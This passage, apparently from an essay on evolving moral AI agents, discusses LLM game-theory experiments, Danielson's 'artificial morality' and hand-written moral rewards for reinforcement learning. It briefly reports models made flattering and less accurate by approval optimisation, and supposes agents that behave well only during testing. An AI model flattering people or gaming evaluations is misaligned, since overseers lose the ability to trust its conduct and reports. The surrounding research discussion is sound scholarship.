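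Five models played 3,950 games, and Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, which is a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually paid its share for nine rounds and skipped the last. Within one group, whoever pays less has the higher expected payoff, even though skipping the last round often made the whole group miss the target. At 90% risk, groups produced by this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random.

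In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always contributed exactly its share. Agents were now also competing with members of other groups, so they no longer gained an advantage by ruining their own group. Sharing among the robots in Waibel and colleagues' experiment depended on the same condition. This explanation is more secure than the result itself, because a different model won when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues, in which evolving prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial when selection acted on groups.

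### Creating morality or sorting it

The main objection to using these experiments as evidence for the evolutionary proposal is that the agents started with human morality. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including novels, laws, religious texts and research on tit for tat, and developers then usually train them further to be helpful. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) compares this training data to a "genetic memory" of human strategic knowledge. Selection may only be sorting attitudes that the models already had. In the studies by Zhou, Zúñiga Bolívar and Willis, selection could do little more than that, because the researchers named the attitudes in the prompts.

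Sorting is part of evolution, and a builder may not care where an agent's morality came from. But the proposal was to obtain moral behaviour without human examples, and the language models behind these agents were trained on billions of them. Selection can also favour less moral behaviour, as it did in the groups of 64.

The donor game is harder to dismiss, because Claude's strategies became more elaborate over the generations. Selection could be building something new, or the model may tend to add detail whenever it reads some strategies and writes another. A neutral control, in which the program chose the survivors at random, would help to tell these apart. If the strategies became just as elaborate, selection would not be the cause. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran such a control for agents that solve arithmetic problems in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They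 point out that Vallinder and Hughes had no such control and could not rule out this kind of bias.

Experiments without mutation need only a comparison with chance. Zúñiga Bolívar included one. Zhou and colleagues did not report one, but their table allows a rough version. The four types survived 34 times in total, so each would average 8.5 if type made no difference. Universal agents survived 12 times and selfish agents 4, which suggests that selection had an effect, although 20 runs is a small sample. Such comparisons can't show where the successful attitudes came from, only that selection had an effect.

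Disguising the game tests whether a model is repeating text about that game from its training data. In Zúñiga Bolívar's balanced populations without mistakes, aggression took over in an average of 5% of runs when the prompt described the game openly and 15% when the prompt disguised it. With an aggressive majority, the figures were 24% and 51%. The disguise made aggression more successful for all four models. Cooperation's advantage therefore seems to depend partly on recognising the prisoner's dilemma, but aggression still did worse than chance when the game was disguised. The disguised strategies also had to be translated back into the game, which may have damaged some of them.

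Changing the payoffs is a better test, because an agent that cooperates for a reason should stop when that reason disappears. Huynh and colleagues included games with no risk of loss, in which paying into the pool helped nobody. The table shows the average amount each player paid, out of 40.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, and only own cash matters |
|---|---|---|---|
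| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models paid even when they got nothing for it, and removing words such as "disaster" and "must" from the prompt hardly changed that. Telling them that only their own cash mattered stopped most of the payments. But at a risk of 10%, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went back to paying about 20 units, although paying nothing would have left them with 36 on average. In separate questions about other risk levels, both models usually identified the option with the higher average payoff, then paid the same amount as before.

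This is the best evidence for the objection, because the models in these games cooperated without any selection, out of something like habit. If an evolutionary experiment started with such agents and ended with cooperation, the cooperation could easily have been there from the beginning.

Comparing models trained on different text could show how much the starting point matters. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from four Chinese companies, but had one outside model turn all the strategies into programs so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. With the open description of the game, equal starting shares and no mistakes, aggression took over in 5% of runs on average, the same as for the four Western models. The rate varied more by company than by country, ranging among the Chinese models from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek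 V4 Pro.

The language of the prompt can also affect how cooperation evolves. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks for 100 generations, with evolving prompts in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation persisted in all three languages, but the Hindi populations drifted towards defection and the French ones were the most volatile. The game was the same, so some of the difference probably comes from what the model learned from text in each language.

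The type of training also affects how agents behave before any selection. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *SODE* that models trained mainly to follow instructions often failed to retaliate against defectors, while models trained to reason at length tended to pursue immediate gains. Reminding the reasoning models to maximise their total payoff over all rounds made several of them more reciprocal.

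Every model in these comparisons had learned from human moral writing. The decisive experiment would be to train a model on text with as little moral writing as possible, disguise the game, and run the population with and without selection. If cooperation grew only with selection, evolution would have created it. Axelrod's random strings and Waibel's robots did start without human morality, but they evolved only reciprocity and sharing among clones, which are much simpler than the moral types that Zhou and colleagues could write into a prompt.

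## Why no simple fitness measure picks out the moral agent

The fourth premise is that builders can choose a fitness measure that makes moral behaviour evolve. Wallach doubted this, asking how anyone would describe the survival of the "most moral". He also tried the survival of the "most good" and of the just, but these two wordings may not pick out the same agents. An agent that robs one person to help five might count as good but not just.

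Wallach suspects that greed may be essential to evolution, which would make a fitness measure harder to choose. The greed could be for anything the builder counts, because selection favours agents that collect more of it than their rivals. If the builder counted rescues, a robot could raise its fitness by getting other robots into trouble and then rescuing them.

Survival and payoff are easy to measure without moral terms, but selecting for them produces whatever behaviour increases them, whether or not it is moral. A measure such as "acts justly" is closer to the builder's aim, but a program can't count just acts until somebody has decided which acts are just. That decision seems to need a moral theory, which the bottom-up approach was supposed to do without.

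### When more cooperation leaves a population worse off

An agent's own payoff is the simplest fitness measure that uses no moral terms, and the least promising. It rewards exploitation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and repeating the game discourages exploitation only if the other player retaliates. Axelrod's highest-scoring players exploited the one opponent that did not retaliate. An agent that treats others well only when they can retaliate is prudent, but few people would call it moral.

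Getting agents to cooperate often takes rewards or punishments, and someone has to supply the resources for them. Counting cooperative moves instead of points leaves this out. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) therefore compares the cooperation rate with social welfare, the total payoff of everyone in the population after subtracting those resources.

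The simulated populations had 50 agents and three strategies for a one-round prisoner's dilemma. One strategy always cooperated and one always defected. The third cooperated and then gave up some of its own payoff to change the other player's, punishing defectors in some simulations and rewarding cooperators in others.

The running example shows that more cooperation does not always mean more welfare. Suppose a player loses 1 point by punishing or rewarding another player, whose payoff then falls or rises by 3. A punisher who meets a defector ends up with 0 points instead of 1, and the defector gets 1 instead of 4. Their combined payoff is 1 point, whereas two defectors would have earned a total of 4. When two rewarders meet, each earns 3, loses 1 by rewarding the other and receives 3 as a reward, ending up with 5.

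The table gives the average payoff in a large population of randomly paired agents. In each column, all the cooperators are of the same kind and everyone else defects.

| Share who cooperate | Plain cooperators | Punishers | Rewarders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.38 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 75% | 2.75 | 2 | 3.88 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A population in which three quarters of the agents cooperate and punish is no better off than one in which everybody defects. A builder who ranked populations by cooperation rate would still place it above one in which half the agents cooperate but don't punish, even though agents there earn half a point more on average.

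Han and colleagues found the same conflict in their simulations. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, but reward usually produced more welfare. Harsher punishment for the same cost tended to raise cooperation and lower welfare. Punishment costs nothing once everyone cooperates, as the bottom row of the table shows, but mutation keeps producing new defectors to punish. A higher mutation rate made punishment even worse for welfare.

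Some of reward's advantage comes from the assumed payoffs. If a reward takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the receiver, two agents can both gain points just by rewarding each other. Whether anything in the real world works this way depends on what the points represent.

The cooperation rate can also mislead when selection is weak. In simulations where payoffs had almost no influence on which strategies spread, about two thirds of the agents cooperated even if the incentives had no effect, because two of the three strategies were cooperative.

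Han and colleagues also studied an outside institution that funds the incentives, and subtracted its spending from welfare. When each point spent on rewards gave cooperators only 0.7 points, welfare was highest at about 50% cooperation. When each point spent on punishment took 3 points from defectors, welfare was highest at about 80%. Above those levels, the extra spending exceeded the benefit of more cooperation.

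*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) derives the best size for such incentives. If cooperators receive less than the institution spends, the best reward is either nothing or close to the amount that cancels the advantage of defecting. One case in the paper is the running example with 2 points taken off every payoff, in a population of 100. Defecting then earns 1.02 points more than cooperating, and each point the institution spends gives a cooperator 0.8 points. Under strong selection, the best spending is therefore about 1.28 points per cooperator. The best punishment is often zero. The paper's example of a nonzero best punishment uses a game in which cooperating gives the other player 25 times what the cooperator gives up, compared with twice in the running example.

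The exact size of the best reward may be unreliable, because the calculation adds up welfare only until one type has taken over. An incentive that leaves the two types evenly matched prolongs the contest, which raises the sum even if nobody is better off at any moment. This probably explains why the two papers differ. When cooperators receive exactly what the institution spends, Nguyen and colleagues found one best reward, with welfare falling beyond it. Han and colleagues averaged over the long run and found that welfare levels off instead.

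The conflict also appears when agents interact only with their neighbours. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, with an institution that paid cooperators whenever their number fell below a threshold. Among the payment schemes that kept at least 90% of agents cooperating, the cheapest often did not give the highest welfare.

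### Whose payoffs count

These results suggest selecting for total payoff directly, which Han and colleagues recommend, especially when it is unclear or debatable which behaviour to promote. But the total does not depend on how the payoff is divided. Suppose that all ten members of one group cooperate and earn 3 points each, for a total of 30. In another group, eight members force the other two to work for them. The eight earn 4 points each and the two earn nothing, for a total of 32, so selection for total payoff favours the second group.

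Han and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer a fairer distribution even if the total is lower. The problem does not arise in their model, because any agent can meet any other and all cooperators get the same payoff. Agents in a more realistic simulation would have different abilities and positions, so a majority could profit from mistreating a minority.

A group total also leaves out everyone outside the group. If a team takes 10 points from outsiders and wastes half of them, its total still rises by 5. Zhou and colleagues' kin-focused agents, the most successful type in the baseline setting, had instructions that similarly favoured kin over outsiders.

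The builder can correct both faults by including the outsiders in the total and giving extra weight to the worst off. But then they have to decide whether animals and future people count, and how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Even using the plain total is a moral choice, because it amounts to utilitarianism with points in place of wellbeing.

### Danielson's virtuous robots

The philosopher Peter Danielson offered a way out of the dilemma in his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*. He argued that a moral agent constrains the pursuit of its own interests and, as a result, does better than an unconstrained agent. If he is right, a builder can select for payoff and still get moral agents.

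Danielson wanted to justify morality without assuming any moral ideas. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of the book, explains the attraction. If there are non-moral reasons to be moral, acting immorally is a failure of reason, whereas if the only reasons are moral ones, it remains an open question whether someone who ignores them is being unreasonable.

The legal philosopher Lothar Philipps writes in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994) that Danielson refused to call tit for tat moral, because it gives up points now only to earn more later. Danielson thought that an agent must show it is moral in a single encounter with no prospect of future gain. His agents were programs that could read each other's strategies before they moved, and he let the strategies compete on Darwinian principles.

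Four strategies matter most:

- The unconditional cooperator always cooperates.
- The straightforward maximiser always defects.
- The conditional cooperator, which Danielson took from the philosopher David Gauthier, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it.
- The reciprocal cooperator, Danielson's own invention, cooperates only with those who would defect if it defected. It exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless.

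With the payoffs of the running example, the row player earns the following.

| | Unconditional | Maximiser | Conditional | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Maximiser** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Conditional** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reciprocal** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If all four are equally common, the unconditional cooperator averages 2 points, the maximiser 2.5, the conditional cooperator 2.75 and the reciprocal cooperator 3. Both kinds of constrained agent beat the maximiser, as Danielson claimed. But the reciprocal cooperator does best, because it does at least as well as the conditional cooperator against everyone and better against unconditional cooperators, which it exploits.

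Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster". In Philipps's example, a conditionally cooperative merchant charges every customer a fair price, while a reciprocally cooperative one does so only if the customer bargains.

Danielson defended his agent, the reciprocal cooperator, by pointing to its effect on society. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, whom maximisers easily exploit. Philipps compares the reciprocal cooperator to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes.

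The payoffs support this part of the defence. In a population of unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and maximisers, the maximisers do better than the conditional cooperators whenever the unconditional cooperators outnumber the conditional ones. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, they do better than the maximisers however many unconditional cooperators there are. The unconditional cooperators also disappear, although they never harmed anyone.

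Philipps thinks the argument collapses when applied to real people instead of rabbits. A state that reasoned this way would get rid of asylum seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of their targets. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed.

This conclusion seems right, at least about payoff as a measure of morality. The scores show which strategy spreads, but not whether Gauthier was right to call it a monster. Danielson doesn't rely on the scores alone to defend it. He also makes the moral claim that society is better off without maximisers. Someone could accept that claim and still object to how the reciprocal cooperators bring such a society about.

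His result also requires agents to be able to tell conditional cooperators from maximisers. In a population of conditional cooperators, honest members earn 3 points each. A maximiser earns 4 from a partner it deceives and 2 from one it doesn't. If it deceives more than half of its partners, it does better than the honest members, and selection would favour agents that only appear to constrain themselves.

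Which strategy wins also depends on the game. Danielson's tournaments also used Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Philipps gives the example of two farmers who live behind the same dike when a storm is coming. Each would rather leave the work to the other, but if neither works, the dike breaks. The winning strategy is to work if the other farmer refuses and to refuse if the other is willing. Philipps calls the player who gives in to the tough and takes advantage of the soft in this way the "bully".

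### How selecting for one trait changes another

Pilgrim and colleagues showed in October 2026 how selection can go wrong when a builder chooses agents by something easy to measure other than payoff, such as how many tasks an agent completes or how quickly it responds, and hopes that moral conduct will come with it. They used a task where anyone can check what counts as good work.

Twenty agents took part in a simulated market for 25 rounds. They all ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each round, all the agents got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

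Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was replaced. To create the new agent's prompt, the same model took the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors and rewrote it, with instructions to vary the text.

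Nobody told the agents the payment rules, and they had no memory and received no feedback. They couldn't have been trying to please or cheat the market, so only selection could adapt them to the rules.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control, without payments or bankruptcies, to see what rewriting alone would do. In each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen members of the population. They ran each of the three conditions ten times, and the table gives the averages.

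| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When tokens cost money, selection favoured short answers and accuracy collapsed, although the rules did not reward mistakes. The model had to write out its working to multiply large numbers reliably, so agents that wrote less made more errors. Some evolved prompts included a description of the agent as a "silent calculator" or the instruction that "silence is mandatory". In the other market, the prompts included instructions to work step by step and check calculations.

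Biologists call traits correlated when they change together because of a shared cause. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between the number of tokens an agent wrote and its accuracy was 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral control, so it came from the model and not from the markets. Removing the agents that wrote the most also removed most of the accurate ones.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral control, by 29 percentage points. This rise was not statistically significant, but ten runs is a small sample, and the model may tend to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them. That tendency could account for about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the control, but token use was not. The collapse in the token market is the most convincing result, because selection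 had to overcome any such tendency.

In this experiment, the remedy is easy because arithmetic has right answers, so the market could charge for both tokens and errors. But the builder has to know which traits matter and measure each one, and nobody has a complete list of the traits that make an agent moral. Pilgrim and colleagues mention other research in which optimising models for human approval made them flatter people at the expense of accuracy. An agent selected for being helpful might likewise become less honest, and a builder who measured only helpfulness would not notice.

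Correlations can also help, if selecting for one good trait brings others with it. The experiment used one model on one kind of problem, so it doesn't show how often correlations help or harm. A builder who selects for a convenient measure therefore doesn't know whether the traits it leaves out will get better or worse.

### Recognising what nobody can define

The alternative is to put moral terms into the measure, which requires some moral judgement. If the builder scores groups by their worst-off member, the group in which everyone earns 3 beats the one in which eight members exploit two. If the builder forbids betraying a cooperator, the conditional cooperator beats the reciprocal one. Each rule gives the intuitively right result in its own case, but only because the builder wrote a moral principle into the fitness measure. Evolution then only searches for agents that satisfy the principle,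 much as an engineer would in a top-down approach. Hand-written goals like these may still be useful, but the builder has to choose a moral theory to write them.

The best reply is that people can often recognise moral conduct even if they can't define it. A person can see that an act was cruel without having a theory of cruelty, just as native speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules of grammar. If people judged the agents, the fitness measure would have moral content without anyone having to write a moral theory.

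Philipps's objection to Danielson is an example of this. Few readers need a moral theory to see that a state should not get rid of victims to thwart their attackers. The reply considerably weakens the second half of the dilemma because it shows that a moral measure doesn't need a stated theory.

It still needs moral judgement from outside the simulation, and that judgement has limits. People disagree even about simple agents. Danielson and Gauthier both knew exactly what the reciprocal cooperator does, but one defended it and the other called it a monster. The description of a case also affects the verdict, since killing rabbits to starve foxes sounds much less objectionable than doing the same to people. Judges can assess only the behaviour they see, not the unused letters of an evolved strategy. Using human ratings as fitness raises further problems.

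Relying on human judgement would also defeat one purpose of evolving moral agents. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that such agents would be valuable because they could offer a non-human point of view, which would help people find and correct biases that all humans share. If human approval decided which agents reproduced, the agents would probably inherit those biases. This matters less to a builder who only wants machines that behave acceptably.

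### Moral behaviour and moral reasons

Even a perfect measure of moral behaviour might not pick out a moral agent. For Gudmunsen, a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would hurt someone, and be autonomous enough to be responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen compares three animals to show that helpful behaviour can have very different sources.

Bees sacrifice themselves for the hive through rigid biological responses that they don't control. Bees could in principle evolve more such responses, but a bee can't adapt to a new moral situation.

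Chimpanzees are more flexible. They respond to others with something like anger, sympathy or contrition, and they have some grasp of what others want. They can also be torn between selfish and helpful impulses. In an example Gudmunsen borrows from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a chimpanzee holds a leafy branch while an ally stands nearby. The chimpanzee hesitates, then pushes a small bunch of leaves towards the ally with a stiff arm and its face turned away.

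Humans can also use concepts. They can work out that if wellbeing matters and animals have it, then animals matter too, even without feeling any particular sympathy for them. They can also rethink a practice such as punishment and decide that it should reform offenders instead of satisfying a desire for revenge. Gudmunsen thinks that only humans respond to moral reasons well enough to count as moral agents, and that they can do so because they use concepts.

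A fitness measure based on behaviour can't distinguish these abilities unless the test requires them. Waibel and colleagues' robots were more like bees than like people, but an agent that shared food because it understood that others were hungry would have earned the same score in their arena. The two would behave differently only in a new situation. If the food were poisoned, for example, only the agent that understood why it shared would have a reason to stop.

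Harder and more varied tests would help, because rigid responses fail more often as situations multiply. At some point, understanding why helping is good may be the simplest way for an agent to do well. But no set of tests covers every situation, and an agent that understands moral reasons could use that understanding to look good during testing.

Gudmunsen's other condition, autonomy, creates a problem for any builder who manages to specify the goal precisely. On this account, an agent is not autonomous if someone else's action is the real source of what it does. Designed machines normally fail this test, but evolved ones might pass because natural forces would be the source of their behaviour, as they are for much of human behaviour. Gudmunsen therefore considers evolution the most promising route to artificial moral agents.

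But Gudmunsen doubts that present systems qualify even when builders use evolutionary methods, because the designer's choices still largely determine what the system does. It seems to follow that the more exactly a builder specifies moral behaviour in the fitness measure, the less the resulting conduct belongs to the agent. The builder may end up with a well-behaved machine instead of a moral agent, though that would be enough for most practical purposes. The argument depends on a disputed view of autonomy. Parents also raise children with particular values in mind, so Gudmunsen has to argue that this influence is too limited to make the children's actions their parents' doing.

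### What evolved and what is right

Hume's point about facts and obligations suggests that explaining how a behaviour spread does not show that it is right. If so, a builder cannot avoid the need for a moral standard by defining morality as whatever evolves under suitable conditions and then simulating those conditions realistically.

Small changes in the experiments' set-up changed what evolved. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, collective users were much rarer in large groups, even though each contribution added the same amount to the group's total regardless of group size. If what evolves determined what is right, selfishness would be more acceptable in a large group just because it spreads more easily there.

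A simple fitness measure would not pick out the moral agent even if it were applied only under selected conditions, such as those in which early humans lived. Those conditions also favoured behaviour that people now condemn, such as violence against outsiders. Anyone who picks out the admirable part of that inheritance is using a moral standard, and so is a builder who runs a simulation many times and keeps the populations that turned out well.

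An evolved creature may still be able to know what is right. Humans evolved too, and Gudmunsen points out that they can suppress a biological drive when they believe that acting on it would do harm. The ability to criticise one's own impulses presumably also evolved. So did the ability to do arithmetic, but reproductive success is not the test of whether a sum is correct.

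## Goals written by hand as moral rewards

A builder who accepts that the goal must contain some morality can write it down directly. In reinforcement learning, the game still awards points, but the agent computes an intrinsic reward based on a moral theory and learns to maximise that instead. If the intrinsic reward is the two players' combined points, for example, the agent has a reason to give up a point whenever its partner gains more than one. The theory supplies only the goal, and the agent has to learn from experience how to reach it.

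In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) turned several ethical theories into rewards of this kind and let the resulting agents play one another. They later tried the same rewards in larger populations and on a language model.

### Five moral rewards

In the formulas below, *R* is the agent's payoff in a round, *R′* is its partner's, and *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) is a fixed number the programmer chooses.

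- **Utilitarian:** *R* + *R′*, the total payoff.
- **Deontological:** −*ξ* if the agent defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Deontological theories judge acts by whether they follow a norm, and the norm here is not to defect against a cooperator.
- **Equality:** 1 − |*R* − *R′*| / (*R* + *R′*), which is 1 when both get the same and falls as the gap grows.
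- **Kindness:** *ξ* if the agent cooperates, and 0 otherwise.
- **Mixed:** *β* × equality + (1 − *β*) × kindness, where *β* is the weight on equality.

The table shows each reward for the running example, with *ξ* = 5. The mixed agent has equal weights and a kindness bonus of 1, so that both parts use the same scale.

| Agent, partner | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
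|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperates, defects | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Defects, cooperates | 4 | 5 | −5 or 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defects, defects | 2 | 4 | −5 or 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A utilitarian agent gets 1 more by cooperating, whatever its partner does, so it has a reason to cooperate even with a partner that always defects. So does the kind agent, whose reward doesn't depend on the payoffs. It would keep cooperating even in a game where cooperation hurt both players.

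The equality agent gets a reward of 1 whether both players cooperate or both defect, although both are better off when they cooperate. It therefore has a reason to match its partner but not to prefer mutual cooperation. Philosophers raise a similar objection to equality as an ideal, called the levelling-down objection. If only equality matters, making the better-off worse off is an improvement even when nobody gains.

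Adding kindness solves this, but the agent's behaviour then depends on how the two virtues are weighted. With equal weights, the mixed agent cooperates with a defector, because cooperating earns it 0.7 and defecting earns 0.5. If the weight on equality is above five eighths, it defects against defectors and still gets more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. That seems closer to what most people would want, but neither virtue gives the builder a reason to choose a weight that high.

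The deontological penalty depends on the partner's previous move, so it can apply in either of the bottom two rows. If the partner has just cooperated, the agent loses 5 for defecting. If the partner has just defected, the agent gets 0 whatever it does. This is half of tit for tat, since the agent must return cooperation but need not retaliate. Two deontological agents could defect against each other for ever without penalty, because neither would have just cooperated.

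### Who cooperates and who exploits whom

Tennant and colleagues gave these rewards to agents that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a separate estimate of each move's long-run value in each situation. They paired all the types with one another, including a selfish one that learned from its own points, for 10,000 rounds in each of three games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the rewards largely determine what each pair has a reason to do. Utilitarian, kind and equally weighted mixed agents cooperate with everybody, so they do well with one another. A selfish partner can keep defecting against them without consequence, earning 4 points a round while they earn 1. The cooperators still have no reason to change. For example, the utilitarian agent's intrinsic reward is 5 when its partner exploits it, and would fall to 4 if it defected back.

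An equality agent has a reason to match a selfish partner's defection, which leaves both with 2 points. It can cooperate with a partner that cooperates reliably, but two equality agents may settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. A deontological agent may defect against a constant defector but gets no reward for doing so, so whether it protects itself depends on chance during learning.

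The temptation is different in the other two games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone has to sacrifice some of their own payoff to do a job or everyone suffers, as with Philipps's two farmers behind the dike. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to volunteer if its partner won't. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and a hunter who tries alone gets the worst payoff. Even a selfish agent does best by cooperating if its partner cooperates, so a moral reward helps mainly by making one agent willing to cooperate first.

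### A norm with a loophole

Unlike these experiments, those in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) let agents choose their partners. Each population had 16 agents. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played one round with it. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0.

The nine types were the utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents, an antisocial version of each with the opposite goal, and a selfish agent. Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other types, and the researchers ran each population 20 times.

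Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority did best, with about 70% of agents cooperating by the end. With a deontological majority, about 60% did, even though the deontological agents nearly always cooperated. They had learned to choose antisocial partners, who defected against them.

This apparently self-destructive choice follows from the reward. An agent can break the norm only if its partner has just cooperated, so the safest partner is one who never cooperates. All the agents made a random move 5% of the time, so even a perfectly trained cooperator defected in about one round in 40. With a penalty of 5, these slips lowered an agent's reward by an average of 0.125 a round against cooperators and by nothing against defectors. This difference is small, but the agents had no other reason to prefer one partner to another, because the same reward trained both their moves and their choice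 of partner.

The deontological agents obeyed their norm against betraying cooperators almost perfectly, but they did so by avoiding cooperators. As a result, the antisocial agents earned especially high payoffs. A person who held this norm would presumably also want to interact with cooperators, but the designers had not included that in the reward formula.

The equality agents had a better effect on selfish agents, which mostly defected in the other populations. Where equality agents were the majority, the selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time, and the equality agents cooperated at about the same rate. But the equality agents never became reliably cooperative, and the equal outcomes they did reach came from mutual defection as often as from mutual cooperation.

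Across the populations, selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more points than the moral ones, and the deontological agents earned the least. A genetic algorithm that used points as fitness would therefore have removed most of the moral agents. They persisted because the experiment had no selection and kept each agent's goal fixed. This is an advantage of writing the goal by hand, but it also means the experiment can't show whether such agents would survive competition.

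### Virtues in BridgeWorld

Kindness and equality are virtues in a limited sense, since each is a single formula for a single game. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, built agents with several virtues that they could refine through experience. The agents live in BridgeWorld, a central island with bridges to four others. Food grows on only one of the outer islands at a time, and agents may fall into the water when they cross a bridge.

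The agents face three kinds of choice:

- If another agent asks where the food is, they can tell the truth or lie.
- If someone who crossed the same bridge falls in, they can attempt a rescue, at the risk of drowning too, or ignore the call.
- If a hungry agent begs, they can give away food or refuse.

Helping never benefits the helper at the time, but every agent may need help later. If nobody helps, more agents die than necessary. But agents that help without limit drown in hopeless rescues or starve after giving away their last food, and selfish agents can take advantage of them.

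Stenseke gives each agent three virtues, modelled on Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes. Courage lies between cowardice and recklessness, generosity between selfishness and selflessness, and honesty between deceitfulness and truthfulness. Each virtue is a number from −1 to +1 that affects how the agent responds and whether it asks for help. For example, when an agent doesn't know where the food is, it asks only if its generosity is below 0.5.

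The designer decides what counts as doing well, which Stenseke calls the agent's eudaimonia, after the Greek word for flourishing. One such goal is to receive more praise and less blame from others. The program reinforces a virtue when the action it produced increases the agent's eudaimonia, and weakens the virtue when the action decreases it. An agent can also learn from an exemplar, which is any agent with the same goal that has been more successful at reaching it.

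Stenseke reports that the agents learned to handle the cooperation problems. The design has an advantage over the formulas for the prisoner's dilemma because nobody tells the agent how brave or generous to be. The agent can find the right amount by trial and error, and that amount depends on how dangerous the water is and how others behave. But praise is a doubtful goal for a moral agent, because the same learning rule would make agents crueller in a society that praised cruelty.

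Stenseke also explains why evolution should not determine the goal and the structure. In 2017, the philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean proposed evolving populations of neural networks until one had a minimal set of virtues that solved enough moral problems. Stenseke objects that this search has no practical limit and that the proposal's definition of fitness is ambiguous, so excellent agents might never appear even with infinite computing power. This objection combines Wallach's two doubts. Stenseke answers both by fixing the goal in advance and leaving only the virtues to be learned.

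### A moral reward for a language model

In games with two moves, the agents had only their rewards to learn from. A language model already has some concept of cooperation, so training it on one game might teach it a principle it could use elsewhere. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters.

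The researchers gave the model the payoffs (again 4, 3, 1 and 0) and the previous round, and told it to aim for the highest possible score. To discourage it from repeating earlier training text about the prisoner's dilemma, they left out the game's name and called the moves "action1" and "action2". The model lost 6 points for any other answer. It usually played against tit for tat. After each batch of games, the training algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

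The model trained on its own game payoff learned to defect. This was a poor result even for a selfish agent, because against tit for tat, constant defection soon earns only 1 point a round, while constant cooperation earns 3. The training probably rewarded each answer only for the payoff in that round.

The moral rewards worked better. The deontological model almost entirely stopped defecting against cooperators and began to cooperate in general, which its reward did not require. The utilitarian model reached mutual cooperation with tit for tat. When the researchers trained a model on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500, it partly unlearned its selfish behaviour during training, and in later tests behaved much like the models trained on moral rewards from the start.

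A fourth reward combined the game payoff with a penalty of 3 for defecting against someone who had just cooperated. With these payoffs, defecting gains 1 point in any round. The penalty outweighs that gain after a partner cooperates, but no penalty applies after a partner defects, so the best policy for a single round is tit for tat. The trained model avoided defecting against cooperators and cooperated about half the time overall. Tit for tat would do the same against a copy of itself, because each match began from a random earlier round.

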